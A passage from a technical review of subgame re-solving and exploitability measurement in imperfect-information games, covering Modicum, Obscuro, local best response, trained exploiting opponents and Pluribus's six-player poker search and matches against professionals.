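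*Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues, 2019) showed that this method and DeepStack's are two cases of the same theory. In both, the value at the depth limit depends on the strategy that led there. DeepStack's network takes the ranges as inputs, while in this method the opponent responds to the strategy by choosing how to continue. For example, if the program plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, the opponent continues with rock and the program loses an average of 1/3.

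Kovařík and colleagues distinguished three kinds of optimal value function. The weakest is correct only for situations that arise under the current strategies. The middle kind also covers situations that one player could bring about by deviating, and the strongest covers every situation. They proved that depth-limited CFR, which works with counterfactual values, needs the middle kind. A list of continuations provides a weaker version of the middle kind, since the opponent's reply is the best only among those on the list.

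They also found that optimal values are not always unique. When the program plays the equilibrium mixture in rock-paper-scissors, every reply is equally good for the opponent. Rock, paper and scissors are each worth 0 to the program if the opponent also plays the equilibrium mixture, but 0, 1 and −2 if the opponent always replies with rock. A network could therefore receive conflicting training examples, though this caused no problems in their experiments.

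*Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* later reused the continuation method for its learned values. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) point out in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* that this method, like other depth-limited methods, assumes rational play beyond the depth limit, so a program that knows its opponent's weaknesses can exploit only a small part of them.

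### Modicum

Brown and colleagues measured exploitability in a version of no-limit hold'em that ends after the flop round. The opponent opened with a bet of 0.75 times the pot, but the blueprint contained only bets of 0.5 and 1 times the pot. The program searched to the end of the first round and estimated each position's values there by averaging its values after the two known bets. It then used safe solving for the flop.

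With one value per position, the program was more exploitable than with pseudo-harmonic translation. Adding values made it much less exploitable, and with 16 values it did almost as well as if the blueprint had included the bet. Solving to the end of the game would have been slightly better, but the subgame would have been about 10,000 times as large.

Modicum is a program built to play full no-limit hold'em. Computing its strategy took 700 core-hours and 16 GB of memory, compared with about 2 million core-hours and 18 TB for Baby Tartanian8 and 250,000 core-hours and 2 TB for Slumbot. During play, Modicum runs on a four-core processor and averages 20 seconds per hand.

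In the first two rounds, Modicum searches to the end of the current round. It uses ten continuations before the flop and stores their values in a 240 MB table. On the flop it uses four: the blueprint and versions biased toward folding, calling and raising. It estimates their values by playing out the rest of the hand three times from each stopping point. From the turn on, it solves to the end of the hand.

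The table shows Modicum's results in mbb/h with 95% confidence intervals, after a correction for luck with AIVAT.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Against Baby Tartanian8, most of the improvement came from solving during play at all, and the extra values added another 16 mbb/h. Against Slumbot, the extra values made a difference of 12 mbb/h, too small to be sure of given these intervals. Brown and colleagues tried to avoid bet sizes that the two opponents would have to round, so rounding probably does not explain Modicum's wins.

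They also trained a small network to replace the simulated hands on the flop. It takes 34 numbers and returns four values, whereas a network that works with ranges takes over 2,000 numbers and returns over 1,000. The program runs the small network only once per stopping point, because the values do not change as the solver adjusts its strategy. With this network, Modicum lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 mbb/h (±10).

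Brown and colleagues think Modicum is probably far less exploitable than either opponent, but the evidence is indirect. The flop experiment tested replies to a single opening bet. Modicum also uses unsafe solving in the first two rounds and the first time it solves on the turn.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos argued in 2018 that their method was also stronger than DeepStack's, which had never beaten a leading program. That argument is much weaker now, because ReBeL and Supremus, which like DeepStack use networks that take ranges as inputs, both beat Slumbot by more than Modicum did. The continuation method still has the advantage of needing little computation, but it requires a blueprint that is already close to equilibrium, and ReBeL learns without one.

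### When there are too many hidden states

All of these poker programs consider every pair of hands the players might hold. This is manageable in hold'em, where each player has one of 1,326 hands and there are at most about 1.6 million pairs. Poker solvers also have shortcuts that make the computation grow with the number of hands instead of the number of pairs.

Conventional subgame solving is much harder in Fog of War chess, also known as dark chess, where players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. A player may have to consider a million possible positions. A conventional subgame would have to include up to 10¹⁸ states, according to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*.

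This set is so large because it includes what each player thinks the other might think. In *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, Zhang and Sandholm give an example in which chance picks a number, here from 1 to 100. The program learns which of the pairs 2–3, 4–5 and so on contains the number, or learns the number itself if it is 1 or 100. The opponent learns which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and so on contains it.

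Suppose the program knows the number is 2 or 3. The opponent is then considering either 1 and 2 or 3 and 4, so the program has to consider all four numbers. But an opponent who thinks the number might be 4 must allow for a program that is considering 4 and 5. This reasoning eventually brings in all 100 numbers, although both players know most of them are impossible.

Knowledge-limited subgame solving stops after a fixed number of these steps. In the simplest version, the program recomputes its strategy only for the states it considers possible, here 2 and 3, and assumes it would follow its blueprint in all others. States 1 and 4 still affect the result, because the opponent has to act the same way with 1 as with 2, and with 4 as with 3. But the program's play in 1 and 4 is fixed, so the solver can add their effect to the opponent's payoffs in advance, and it leaves out states 5 to 100 entirely.

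Zhang and Sandholm do not expect their method to improve on existing solvers in hold'em. Any hand the opponent might hold is compatible with almost every hand the program might have held, so the second step already brings in nearly all the pairs.

### How separate corrections can add up

The simplest version of knowledge-limited solving is not safe. In one of Zhang and Sandholm's examples, the program sees a number from 1 to 100 and the opponent does not. Both then choose heads or tails, and the opponent wins if the choices match. The program's blueprint plays heads 52% of the time, whatever the number. This is a small weakness, since an opponent who always chooses heads wins only 52% of the games.

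Now suppose the number is 17. The solver assumes the program will keep playing heads 52% of the time with the other 99 numbers. To correct the imbalance as far as possible, it plays tails every time with 17, which lowers the overall frequency of heads to 51.48%. This would be an improvement if the program did it only for 17. But it does the same for every number, so it always plays tails, and an opponent who also always plays tails wins every game. Programs that count the same gift in full in several subgames make a similar mistake.

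Zhang and Sandholm describe several ways to restore a guarantee:

- The program can add each solution to its blueprint permanently but use it only in later games. In the example, correcting four different numbers is enough to balance the blueprint, and later solutions take the earlier corrections into account.
- It can decide at random, before play, where it will re-solve, so that no two of the chosen information sets could face the same information set of the opponent. In the game with overlapping pairs, this lets it re-solve half the time. In the heads-or-tails game, it can re-solve only one time in 100. On a hold'em river, where any two of the program's 1,081 hands could face the same opposing hand, the same rule would allow one time in 1,081.
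- If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, re-solving everywhere gives a strategy that no equilibrium strategy of the opponent can exploit. An opponent can still exploit it, but only by playing a strategy that is itself exploitable. This guarantee is of limited use to a program whose blueprint is approximate.

Even without these precautions, knowledge-limited solving reduced exploitability in all the ordinary games that Zhang and Sandholm tested. They weakened the blueprints by mixing in random choices a quarter of the time, then re-solved at every information set with maxmargin. The table gives some of the results, with payoffs scaled to between −1 and 1.

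| Game | Blueprint's exploitability | After re-solving |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.0124 | 0.0015 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.0207 | 0.0191 |
| Liar's dice | 0.181 | 0.125 |
| Goofspiel, prizes in random order | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Matching pennies with 100 numbers | 0.0013 | 0.0098 |

In the last game, designed for the paper, exploitability rose more than sevenfold, so the danger is real. The results for the other games are encouraging, but exploitability in Leduc hold'em fell by only 8%, and all of these games are small.

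*Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) presents a version with a safety proof. It also introduces opponent-limited solving, which shrinks the subget further by restricting how the opponent can reach it and act in it, but keeps only part of the safety guarantee. Both methods were orders of magnitude faster than conventional subgame solving in medium-sized poker games, and the opponent-limited method improved play in two-player Mahjong, which is too large for conventional methods. Zhang and Sandholm object that the safe version must do at least as well as the blueprint against every possible opponent strategy. This keeps it close to the blueprint, a serious drawback if the blueprint is poor.

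### Obscuro

Zhang and Sandholm's first program for Fog of War chess, from 2021, lost 9–1 to the top-rated human player. Their later program, Obscuro, ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor and won 16–4 against the player who was top-rated in August 2024. It also scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the 2021 program.

Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, about 17,000 on average, but starts its search from only a few hundred of them. It has no blueprint for the whole game, so it uses the strategy from its previous search instead. Because that strategy is often poor, Obscuro also recomputes its own play in the neighbouring states, where the 2021 program kept it fixed. It scored 58% in a 1,000-game match against a version that kept that play fixed.

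At the depth limit, Obscuro uses a single value from the chess engine Stockfish, which assumes that both players can see the whole board. This shortcut fails in rock-paper-scissors. Zhang and Sandholm expect a deep search to offset much of the error, because each extra move gives the opponent more ways to respond, as a longer list of continuations would. Obscuro searches an average of 10.7 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately.

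Obscuro solves the 2014 and maxmargin gadgets together, with one shared game tree below their opening decisions. If the opponent always terminates in the 2014 gadget, the current strategy gives the opponent no more than the alternative payoff for each hidden situation, and Obscuro uses maxmargin. Otherwise it uses the 2014 gadget, which is less sensitive to a single wrong estimate. Obscuro can switch between the two gadgets several times while choosing a move.

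In the 2014 gadget, Obscuro also gives more weight to situations that were likely according to its previous search. These weights matter when the program cannot satisfy all the alternative payoffs. Kubíček and colleagues recommend a prior that draws on similar information, but they use it to choose among strategies that do satisfy all of those payoffs. They expect their method to work with knowledge-limited solving too.

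Limiting how much Obscuro randomizes produced the largest gain in Zhang and Sandholm's tests of individual features. Obscuro chooses among at most three moves when it uses maxmargin and always plays its most probable move when it uses the 2014 gadget. With these limits, it scored 70.2% against a version that randomized more freely. As with Libratus's blueprint, limits like these can improve match results while making a program more predictable. Nobody has measured Obscuro's exploitability, and the usual definition of safety is hard to apply to it because neither its old strategy nor its new one covers the whole game.

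## Measured exploitability of re-solving and fixed strategies

To calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly, researchers need to know what it does with every hand in every situation. A program with a fixed strategy stores all of this in a file. A program that computes its strategy during play produces only the part it needs, and the result may change with the time limit, the random numbers it draws or the data it keeps from earlier hands. DeepStack takes three seconds per action, so researchers could not run it on every public state in a game with more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points.

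### Sound online play

An online algorithm may not have a fixed strategy to measure. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) defines such an algorithm as a rule that maps the player's current information set and the program's memory to action probabilities and an updated memory. If the memory carries over between games, the program can play the same situation differently from one game to the next.

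Soundness, their substitute for exploitability, therefore covers a series of games. An online algorithm is (k, ε)-sound if, over any series of at least k games and against any opponent, its expected average winnings are at least as high as if it had played a fixed strategy from an ε-equilibrium, where neither player could gain more than ε by switching. It is ε-sound if this holds from the first game onwards. For a program that always plays the same strategy, soundness is the same as exploitability. For other programs, soundness is very hard to compute, because the opponent can react to everything that has happened so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of games.

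Šustr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of matching pennies. Player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails. Both players then see one of two equally likely signals, such as a red or green light, and player 2 chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Any strategy that chooses heads half the time on average over the two colours is safe for player 2. For example, player 2 can choose heads on red and tails on green, or toss a fair coin on both colours.

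Suppose player 2 is a program that solves the game again each time it sees a light. On red it finds the first strategy and chooses heads, and on green it finds the second and tosses a coin. Both decisions come from equilibrium strategies, but the program chooses heads 75% of the time, so an opponent who always chooses heads wins an average of 0.5 per game. This could not happen in a game without hidden information, as long as the equilibrium strategies play well from every position.

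Online Outcome Sampling, an algorithm from 2015, has this weakness. It runs a sampling version of CFR on the whole game and concentrates its samples on the current situation. Its developers had said it converges to an equilibrium as search time increases. When Šustr and colleagues ran it for each colour separately, each run produced a complete strategy exploitable by only about 0.001. But in play, the program would take its red decision from one run and its green decision from the other. This combined strategy was still exploitable by 0.17 after a million iterations. They had set the starting regrets so that the runs would tend towards different equilibria, so the 0.17 result is not necessarily typical.

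Memory can also hide a weakness. A program might choose heads in its first game, choose tails the first time it sees the other colour, and repeat those choices after that. A researcher who tests it on both colours will record heads for one and tails for the other, which has an exploitability of 0. But an opponent who knows the program is certain to win the first game by choosing heads. The program breaks even after that, so its average loss over k games is 1/k.

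Querying a program in every situation measures its exploitability correctly if the program always follows a single predetermined strategy. Schmid points out in the thesis *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) that the exploitability of such a program is particularly easy to compute. Šustr and colleagues prove that such a program is ε-sound if its strategy belongs to an ε-equilibrium, and they give DeepStack, Libratus and ReBeL as examples.

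DeepStack fits this description well. Moravčík and colleagues point out that its calculations are deterministic, so the same situation always leads to the same probabilities. Libratus fits less well, since it randomly varied its bet sizes and changed its blueprint overnight. The classification also doesn't include a value for ε. Brown and colleagues note that every search-based program before ReBeL relied at least partly on unsafe solving, so a program's strategy may be poor even if it is fixed.

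### Exact measurements in small games

In a small game, researchers can run the program in every public state, combine the answers into a full strategy and compute an exact best response to it. If the strategy varies randomly between runs, they can either average the exploitability of the runs or measure the exploitability of the average strategy. Suppose a program for ordinary matching pennies settles on always playing heads in half of its runs and always playing tails in the other half. Each run is exploitable by 1, the worst possible result, so the first method gives 1. The average strategy is an even mixture, so the second method gives 0. The first method assumes that the opponent knows the program's random numbers. Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý (2018) consider the second more realistic and use it in *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games*.

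The program follows DeepStack's procedure but solves each subgame by sampling, without a neural network. Its exploitability fell as it got more time per move. In Liar's dice it was less exploitable than the same kind of sampling without re-solving, but in Goofspiel it was more exploitable.

The program also lost matches to information-set Monte Carlo tree search in every game except the smaller version of Liar's dice. This method guesses the hidden information, searches as if the guess were true, and combines the results over many guesses. It is very exploitable in most of these games, but Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý explain that their program did not search for weaknesses in its opponent. Even in Leduc hold'em, the lowest exploitability that *Student of Games* reports for this method, over a range of settings, is 0.465 chips per hand.

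*Student of Games* evaluated its own program with 50 random seeds. For each seed, the search ran in every public state, starting from the beginning of the game so that later searches could build on earlier ones. The paper reports the lowest, average and highest exploitability of the 50 resulting strategies. In Leduc hold'em and on a small Scotland Yard map, exploitability fell with more network training and, for the same network, with more search during play. The second result is direct evidence that computation during play can bring a strategy closer to equilibrium.

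ReBeL picks one of its solver's iterations at random, so only its average strategy is meaningful. Brown and colleagues averaged its strategy over 1,024 runs in several versions of Liar's dice. The averaged strategy was exploitable by 0.015 with one five-sided die per player, 0.024 with one six-sided die and 0.017 with two three-sided dice. These figures are upper bounds because averaging a limited number of runs leaves some random imbalance.

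Ordinary CFR, run on the whole game for the same number of iterations, was exploitable by only 0.001 to 0.002. ReBeL compared better when both used fictitious play, in which each player keeps responding to the other's average strategy so far. Its exploitability was 0.020, 0.040 and 0.020, against 0.024, 0.039 and 0.057 for the whole-game solution. With CFR, the better solver, the fixed strategy was about ten times less exploitable than ReBeL wherever the whole game was small enough to solve.

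### Local best response

Full no-limit hold'em is too large for an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, instead built an opponent that sees the tested program's action probabilities, though not its cards, and looks one action ahead. They call it local best response (LBR). It plays ordinary hands against the program as follows:

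1. At the start of a hand, LBR gives equal probability to every pair of cards the program could hold.
2. After each action by the program, LBR multiplies the probability of each pair by how often the program would take that action with it, then rescales the total to 1. This gives the program's exact range.
3. When it is LBR's turn, it goes through all the cards that could still appear and works out its chance w of winning if nobody bets again. With P chips in the pot and c chips to call, calling is worth wP − (1 − w)c.
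4. For each bet or raise of a further a chips, LBR adds up how often the program would fold, f. It removes the folded hands from the range and computes a new chance of winning, w′. The bet is worth fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)].
5. LBR takes the most valuable action, or folds if none is worth more than 0.

Suppose the pot on the river is 100 chips, LBR faces no bet, and its hand beats 30% of the program's range. Checking is then worth 30 chips. If LBR bets 100, the program folds 70% of its range, including every hand that LBR can beat. The bet is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 chips, so LBR bluffs.

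LBR's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability because no legal strategy, including LBR's, can win more than a perfect opponent. The true figure may be much higher, since LBR does not plan bluffs over several rounds and often bets too early. For example, with stacks of 200 big blinds, a player who always calls loses 50 big blinds per hand to a perfect opponent. That opponent waits until all the cards are dealt, then goes all-in with the better half of its hands. LBR goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning exceeds 50%, so it wins only 34 big blinds per hand. If it has to call in the first two rounds, it wins 49.

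Giving LBR more options can make it win less. Against Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's 2013 competition program, LBR won 1,048 mbb/h when it could only fold or call. When it could also go all-in or bet any of 55 fractions of the pot, it won 619. When it called in the first two rounds and used these 56 bets only on the turn and river, it won 5,062. Researchers try several settings and report the highest result, which is still a valid lower bound on exploitability.

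The test is practical for programs that re-solve because they compute a strategy for all their possible hands at once. Lisý and Bowling estimate that testing n bet sizes takes about n + 1 times as much computation as playing the hand normally.

### Fixed strategies against LBR

Lisý and Bowling used LBR to test four competition programs that group similar hands and play a fixed strategy: the 2013 and 2014 versions of Hyperborean, plus Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. LBR won at least 3,300 mbb/h from each, more than four times what a player loses by folding every hand. The researchers could not test the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, but expected it to be highly exploitable because its developers had removed much of its randomization to save disk space.

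Match results had not shown how exploitable the programs were. The top three programs in the 2016 competition finished within 24 mbb/h of one another. Slumbot beat Act1 there but lost more to LBR, 4,020 mbb/h compared with Act1's 3,302.

Lisý and Bowling conclude that the main cause of these losses is the grouping of hands, not unfamiliar bets. LBR won between 2,597 and 4,040 mbb/h with only pot-sized and all-in bets on the turn and river, sizes that these programs almost always include in their abstractions. Against the 2014 Hyperborean, LBR did no better with the 56 bets than with the sizes in the program's own abstraction.

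A fifth strategy, called Full Cards, does not group hands. To make this possible, its abstraction allows only folding, calling, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200. The strategy took about 14 years of processor time to compute and fills almost 2 TB. LBR lost 536 mbb/h when it used only the bets in the abstraction, but a full best response restricted to the same bets won 90 mbb/h.

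When LBR used the 56 bets on the turn and river, it won 2,403 mbb/h from Full Cards, which translated unfamiliar bets to the nearest size in its abstraction. Random translation reduced this only to about 1,981 (±224). LBR still won 1,849 with only five bet sizes: the smallest legal bet, all-in, and two, four and eight times the pot.

### Programs that re-solve against LBR

Moravčík and colleagues tested DeepStack with four settings of LBR, and LBR lost in all of them:

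- When LBR only folded or called, it lost 428 mbb/h (±87).
- When it called in the first two rounds and then also used pot-sized and all-in bets, it lost 383 (±219).
- When it called in the first two rounds and used the 56 bets on the turn and river, it lost 775 (±255).
- When it called before the flop, used the 56 bets on the flop and only folded or called afterwards, it lost 602 (±214).

The DeepStack paper includes the last setting because DeepStack depends most on its value networks on the flop. The fixed programs lost 847 to 1,227 mbb/h in that setting.

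Moravčík and colleagues also varied the bets that DeepStack considers for its own next action. LBR lost 479 mbb/h when DeepStack considered only a pot-sized bet and all-in, and 406 mbb/h when it considered four bet sizes and all-in. The intervals extend more than 200 mbb/h in each direction, so these results do not differ measurably from the 383 mbb/h that LBR lost to the normal version.

Later programs also beat LBR. ReBeL won 881 mbb/h in the setting with pot-sized and all-in bets on the last two rounds. When LBR could only fold or call, Supremus won 951 mbb/h and *Student of Games* won 434 (±9). These margins do not rank the programs. Exploitability is never negative, so lower bounds of −951 and −434 are equally uninformative. An equilibrium strategy also does not try to win as much as possible from a weak opponent, so a larger win over LBR need not mean better protection against a strong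 one.

The strength of this evidence depends on which actions LBR could take. Full Cards won 424 mbb/h when LBR could only fold or call, almost exactly as much as DeepStack and *Student of Games*, but LBR won 2,403 mbb/h from it when allowed other bet sizes. The fold-or-call test is therefore weak evidence for Supremus and *Student of Games*. Full Cards would also have passed the test that ReBeL passed. Only DeepStack's results include the wide range of bets that LBR used to beat Full Cards.

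Beating LBR does not establish that DeepStack has low exploitability. A perfect opponent limited to familiar bets won 90 mbb/h from Full Cards, which was 626 mbb/h better than LBR's result with the same bets. If LBR falls short by a similar amount against DeepStack, the program could be exploitable by a few hundred mbb/h or hardly at all. LBR also called before the flop in three of the four settings, so the tests provide little evidence about DeepStack's play there. Moravčík and colleagues conclude only that finding any flaws would take a more sophisticated search. DeepStack still did much better than the competition programs, which lost hundreds of mbb/h to an opponent that never bet.

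### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

LBR relies on the rule of thumb that nobody will bet again. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaces this assumption with a trained opponent. Once one player's strategy is fixed, finding the best reply is an ordinary single-player learning problem. The opponent uses a tree search guided by a neural network, draws the hidden cards from the tested program's exact range, and improves by playing against that program repeatedly. Its winnings are again a lower bound on exploitability. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for no-limit hold'em, includes LBR and a similar test that trains an opponent against one program and estimates exploitability from the opponent's match results.

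Timbers and colleagues tested their method on games where the exact exploitability is known. In Leduc hold'em, a perfect opponent wins a total of 4.74 chips over the two seats from a player who acts at random. The trained opponent won 4.72 when it stored values in a table and 4.07 when it used a neural network. In Liar's dice, it won between 94% and 97% of what a perfect opponent would win.

In a much larger hold'em game, the trained opponent found 99% of a random player's exploitability, and LBR found 65%. Against a player who always calls, the trained opponent found 69% and LBR found 99%, because LBR's rule of thumb describes that player exactly. Timbers and colleagues describe the game as no-limit in one place and limit in another. The always-calling player's total loss of 2.33 big blinds over both seats suggests limit, since the same player loses 50 per hand in the no-limit game.

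They tested the method on their own version of AlphaZero, which searches during play, but not on a poker program that re-solves. In Go, the trained opponent learned to beat AlphaZero no matter how many positions it searched, though more search made the weakness take longer to find. The opponent steered the game towards final positions that AlphaZero's network scored wrongly. This AlphaZero had won every game against two established Go programs, yet it was still vulnerable to an opponent trained specifically against it, even when it searched deeply. The weakness depended on a scoring rule that human players would not apply, and Go has no hidden cards, so the result is a warning about learned value functions and not an estimate of how exploitable DeepStack or ReBeL is.

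Training such an opponent for chess or Go took 68 specialized processors about a day. The training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the program being tested. In chess, the opponent learned to exploit an early version of AlphaZero but not later ones, and Timbers and colleagues suspect that it won too rarely against those to learn from its wins.

### Separating re-solving from abstraction and computation

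The table lists the main results. Hold'em results are in mbb/h, Leduc results are in thousandths of a chip per hand, and the rest are in the units of each game. A negative figure means LBR lost. "Familiar bets" are pot-sized and all-in bets.

| Game | Program | Strategy | Measure | Result | Exact or bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-limit hold'em | Hyperborean 2013 | Fixed, groups hands | LBR, 56 bets | 5,062 | Lower bound |
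| No-limit hold'em | Hyperborean 2014 | Fixed, groups hands | LBR, program's own bets | 4,789 | Lower bound |
| No-limit hold'em | Slumbot 2016 | Fixed, groups hands | LBR, familiar bets | 4,020 | Lower bound |
| No-limit hold'em | Act1 2016 | Fixed, groups hands | LBR, 56 bets | 3,302 | Lower bound |
| No-limit hold'em, short stacks | Full Cards | Fixed, all hands | Full best response, familiar bets | 90 | Exact for those bets |
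| No-limit hold'em, short stacks | Full Cards | Fixed, all hands | LBR, familiar bets | −536 | Lower bound |
| No-limit hold'em, short stacks | Full Cards | Fixed, all hands | LBR, 56 bets | 2,403 | Lower bound |
| No-limit hold'em | DeepStack | Re-solving | LBR, four settings | −775 to −383 | Lower bound |
| No-limit hold'em | ReBeL | Re-solving | LBR, familiar bets | −881 | Lower bound |
| No-limit hold'em | Supremus | Re-solving | LBR, fold or call | −951 | Lower bound |
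| No-limit hold'em | *Student of Games* | Re-solving | LBR, fold or call | −434 | Lower bound |
| Liar's dice | ReBeL with CFR | Re-solving | Best response to average of runs | 0.015 to 0.024 | Upper bound |
| Liar's dice | CFR on the whole game | Fixed | Best response | 0.001 to 0.002 | Exact |
| Leduc hold'em | *Student of Games* | Re-solving | Best response, 50 seeds | Falls with training and search | Exact for each seed |
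| Leduc hold'em | Information-set tree search | Search without re-solving | Best response | 465 | Exact |
| Leduc hold'em | Random player | Fixed | Trained opponent | 86% to over 99% of exact value | Lower bound |
| Liar's dice and Goofspiel | Monte Carlo continual re-solving | Re-solving | Best response to average of runs | Falls with time per move | Exact for that average |
| Matching pennies with signals | Online Outcome Sampling | Search without re-solving | Best response | 0.17 | Exact |

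The programs in the hold'em rows differ in more than whether they re-solve or play a fixed strategy, so the rows do not isolate the effect of re-solving. A fixed strategy can be excellent if the game is small enough, as the near-perfect solution of limit hold'em and the CFR results in Liar's dice show.

Full Cards is the most useful comparison because it plays a fixed strategy, like the competition programs, but does not group hands. Using familiar bets, LBR won thousands of mbb/h from the programs that group hands but lost to Full Cards. Part of DeepStack's advantage over the competition programs therefore probably comes from distinguishing hands more finely, which does not require re-solving. The Full Cards game used stacks half as deep, which may account for some of the difference in LBR's results.

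Most methods of grouping hands consider only a hand's current strength and how it might develop, and ignore its history in earlier rounds. Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* that keeping this history produced better fixed strategies in hold'em-style games. A fixed program could therefore reduce some of its losses without any computation during play.

Re-solving helps most clearly against unfamiliar bets. Full Cards needed almost 2 TB with only two bet sizes, and it would be far larger with enough sizes to cover what an opponent might do. DeepStack solves only the current situation, so it can both distinguish hands and respond to the exact bet. With the 56 bets, LBR won 2,403 mbb/h against Full Cards but lost 775 against DeepStack, which fits this explanation. So does Brown and Sandholm's experiment with one missing bet size, in which neither player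 grouped hands and nested solving removed about nine tenths of the exploitability.

*Student of Games* isolates the effect of computation during play by testing one network in Leduc poker with different amounts of search. Earlier tests of safe solving are harder to interpret. When Burch and colleagues in 2014 and Brown and Sandholm in 2017 re-solved a weak blueprint, they also stopped grouping hands in the re-solved part, so the gains combine the effects of re-solving and a finer abstraction. When Burch and colleagues re-solved an almost perfect strategy at the same level of detail, they could only recover what they had deleted.

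A cleaner test in full no-limit hold'em would give a fixed program and a re-solving program the same hands, bet sizes and total computation, then run the same best-response search against both. Neither Lisý and Bowling nor Moravčík and colleagues did this, and the amount of memory the fixed program would need is a serious obstacle.

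## Re-solving with three or more players

The safety guarantees described so far apply to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The 2014 theorem shows that re-solving does not raise the amount a perfect opponent can win, which in these games also limits what the program can lose. With a third player, limiting what each opponent can gain by changing strategy does not limit the program's losses. Suppose one opponent changes strategy in a way that costs the program 5 chips a hand, and all 5 go to the other opponent. The program loses chips even though the opponent who changed strategy gains nothing.

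For the same reason, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its owner a fixed value. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates a further difficulty with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. In equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many such arrangements. Suppose three players choose positions on a clock face. One picks 12 from the equilibrium 12, 4 and 8, another picks 5 from the equilibrium 1, 5 and 9, and the third picks 10 from the equilibrium 2, 6 and 10. Each has followed an equilibrium strategy, but the players at 10 and 12 are two hours apart instead of four. This cannot happen when two players have opposite interests, because any equilibrium strategy for one then forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

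Equilibria are also harder to find. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for computing one in games with three or more players, and CFR's average strategy may not approach one. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that consistently beats strong human players, rather than for an equilibrium.

### How Pluribus chooses an action

Pluribus plays six-player no-limit hold'em with stacks of 100 big blinds. Brown and Sandholm computed its blueprint in eight days on a 64-core server, through self-play with a sampling version of CFR. They estimate that renting the computers would have cost about $144. The blueprint distinguishes every hand in the first betting round and sorts hands into 200 groups in each later round. It allows from 1 to 14 raise sizes, depending on the situation.

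Pluribus normally plays the first round from this blueprint and rounds unfamiliar raises with the pseudo-harmonic mapping. It searches instead if a raise differs by more than one big blind from every size in the blueprint and no more than four players remain. It always searches from the flop on.

Each search starts at the beginning of the current betting round, even if several players have already acted. At the root, Pluribus needs a range for every player, including itself. It calculates these ranges the way DeepStack calculates its own, except that it updates them only when a round ends and assumes that everyone followed the blueprint or, where Pluribus has searched, its latest solution.

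This is unsafe solving, since the opponents may not have played the assumed strategy. Brown and Sandholm chose it because safe methods tend to win less in matches. It also lets Pluribus ignore hands that the assumed strategy would already have folded. Good players fold most hands at their first decision in six-player poker, so ignoring those hands makes the search about four times as fast.

Starting at the beginning of the round reduces the risk. The solver can revise the opponents' strategies for actions they have already taken in that round, so Pluribus does not have to treat their current ranges as fixed. Brown and Sandholm also point to their 2017 experiments, in which unsafe solving that started just after new cards appeared usually did well. But it failed badly in one experiment, and all of them involved only two players.

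When Pluribus searches in the first round, the search stops at the flop. If more than two players see the flop, a search on the flop stops at the turn or just after the second raise, whichever comes first. All other searches run to the end of the hand. Where a search stops early, each remaining player chooses among the same four kinds of continuation that Modicum uses on the flop. The biased versions multiply the probability of folding, calling or raising by five. Pluribus also chooses a continuation, which keeps it from playing too defensively.

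If an opponent makes a bet that the search did not include, Pluribus adds the bet and searches again from the start of the round. The new solution may conflict with what Pluribus has already done. Suppose actions A and B lead to identical play, and the first solution always chooses A while the second always chooses B. If Pluribus has already taken action A, the second solution may contain nonsense for the rest of the hand, because Pluribus would never reach that point by following it. Pluribus therefore keeps the probabilities of the actions it has already taken in the round fixed, but only for the hand it actually holds. Its strategy for other hands can still change, and so can the opponents' strategies.

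Pluribus then plays the strategy from the solver's final iteration, which avoids some poor actions that remain in the average strategy. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this could make Pluribus more exploitable, but they consider the final iteration too unpredictable to exploit. Pluribus runs on two processors and averages 20 seconds per hand when playing copies of itself.

### Pluribus against professionals

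Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats, each with 10,000 hands. All the human players had won more than $1 million at poker. The results below use AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck.

| Format | Pluribus's winnings (mbb/h) | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |

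In the first format, 13 professionals took turns over 12 days and shared $50,000 according to their results. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Elias lost by 40.2 mbb/h (standard error 21.9) and Ferguson by 25.2 (20.2), though Ferguson's loss is not statistically significant on its own. The copies could not deliberately work together, because Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents and has no information about who they are.

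Pluribus probably played better than these professionals, but the evidence is weaker than for Libratus. A two-sided 95% interval for the match against five professionals runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/h, which just includes zero. Brown and Sandholm found it too expensive to test each part of the program separately, so the matches do not show how much the search contributed or whether a safe method would have done better. Pluribus had no safety guarantee, and Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that its methods have no strong theoretical guarantees with more than two players.

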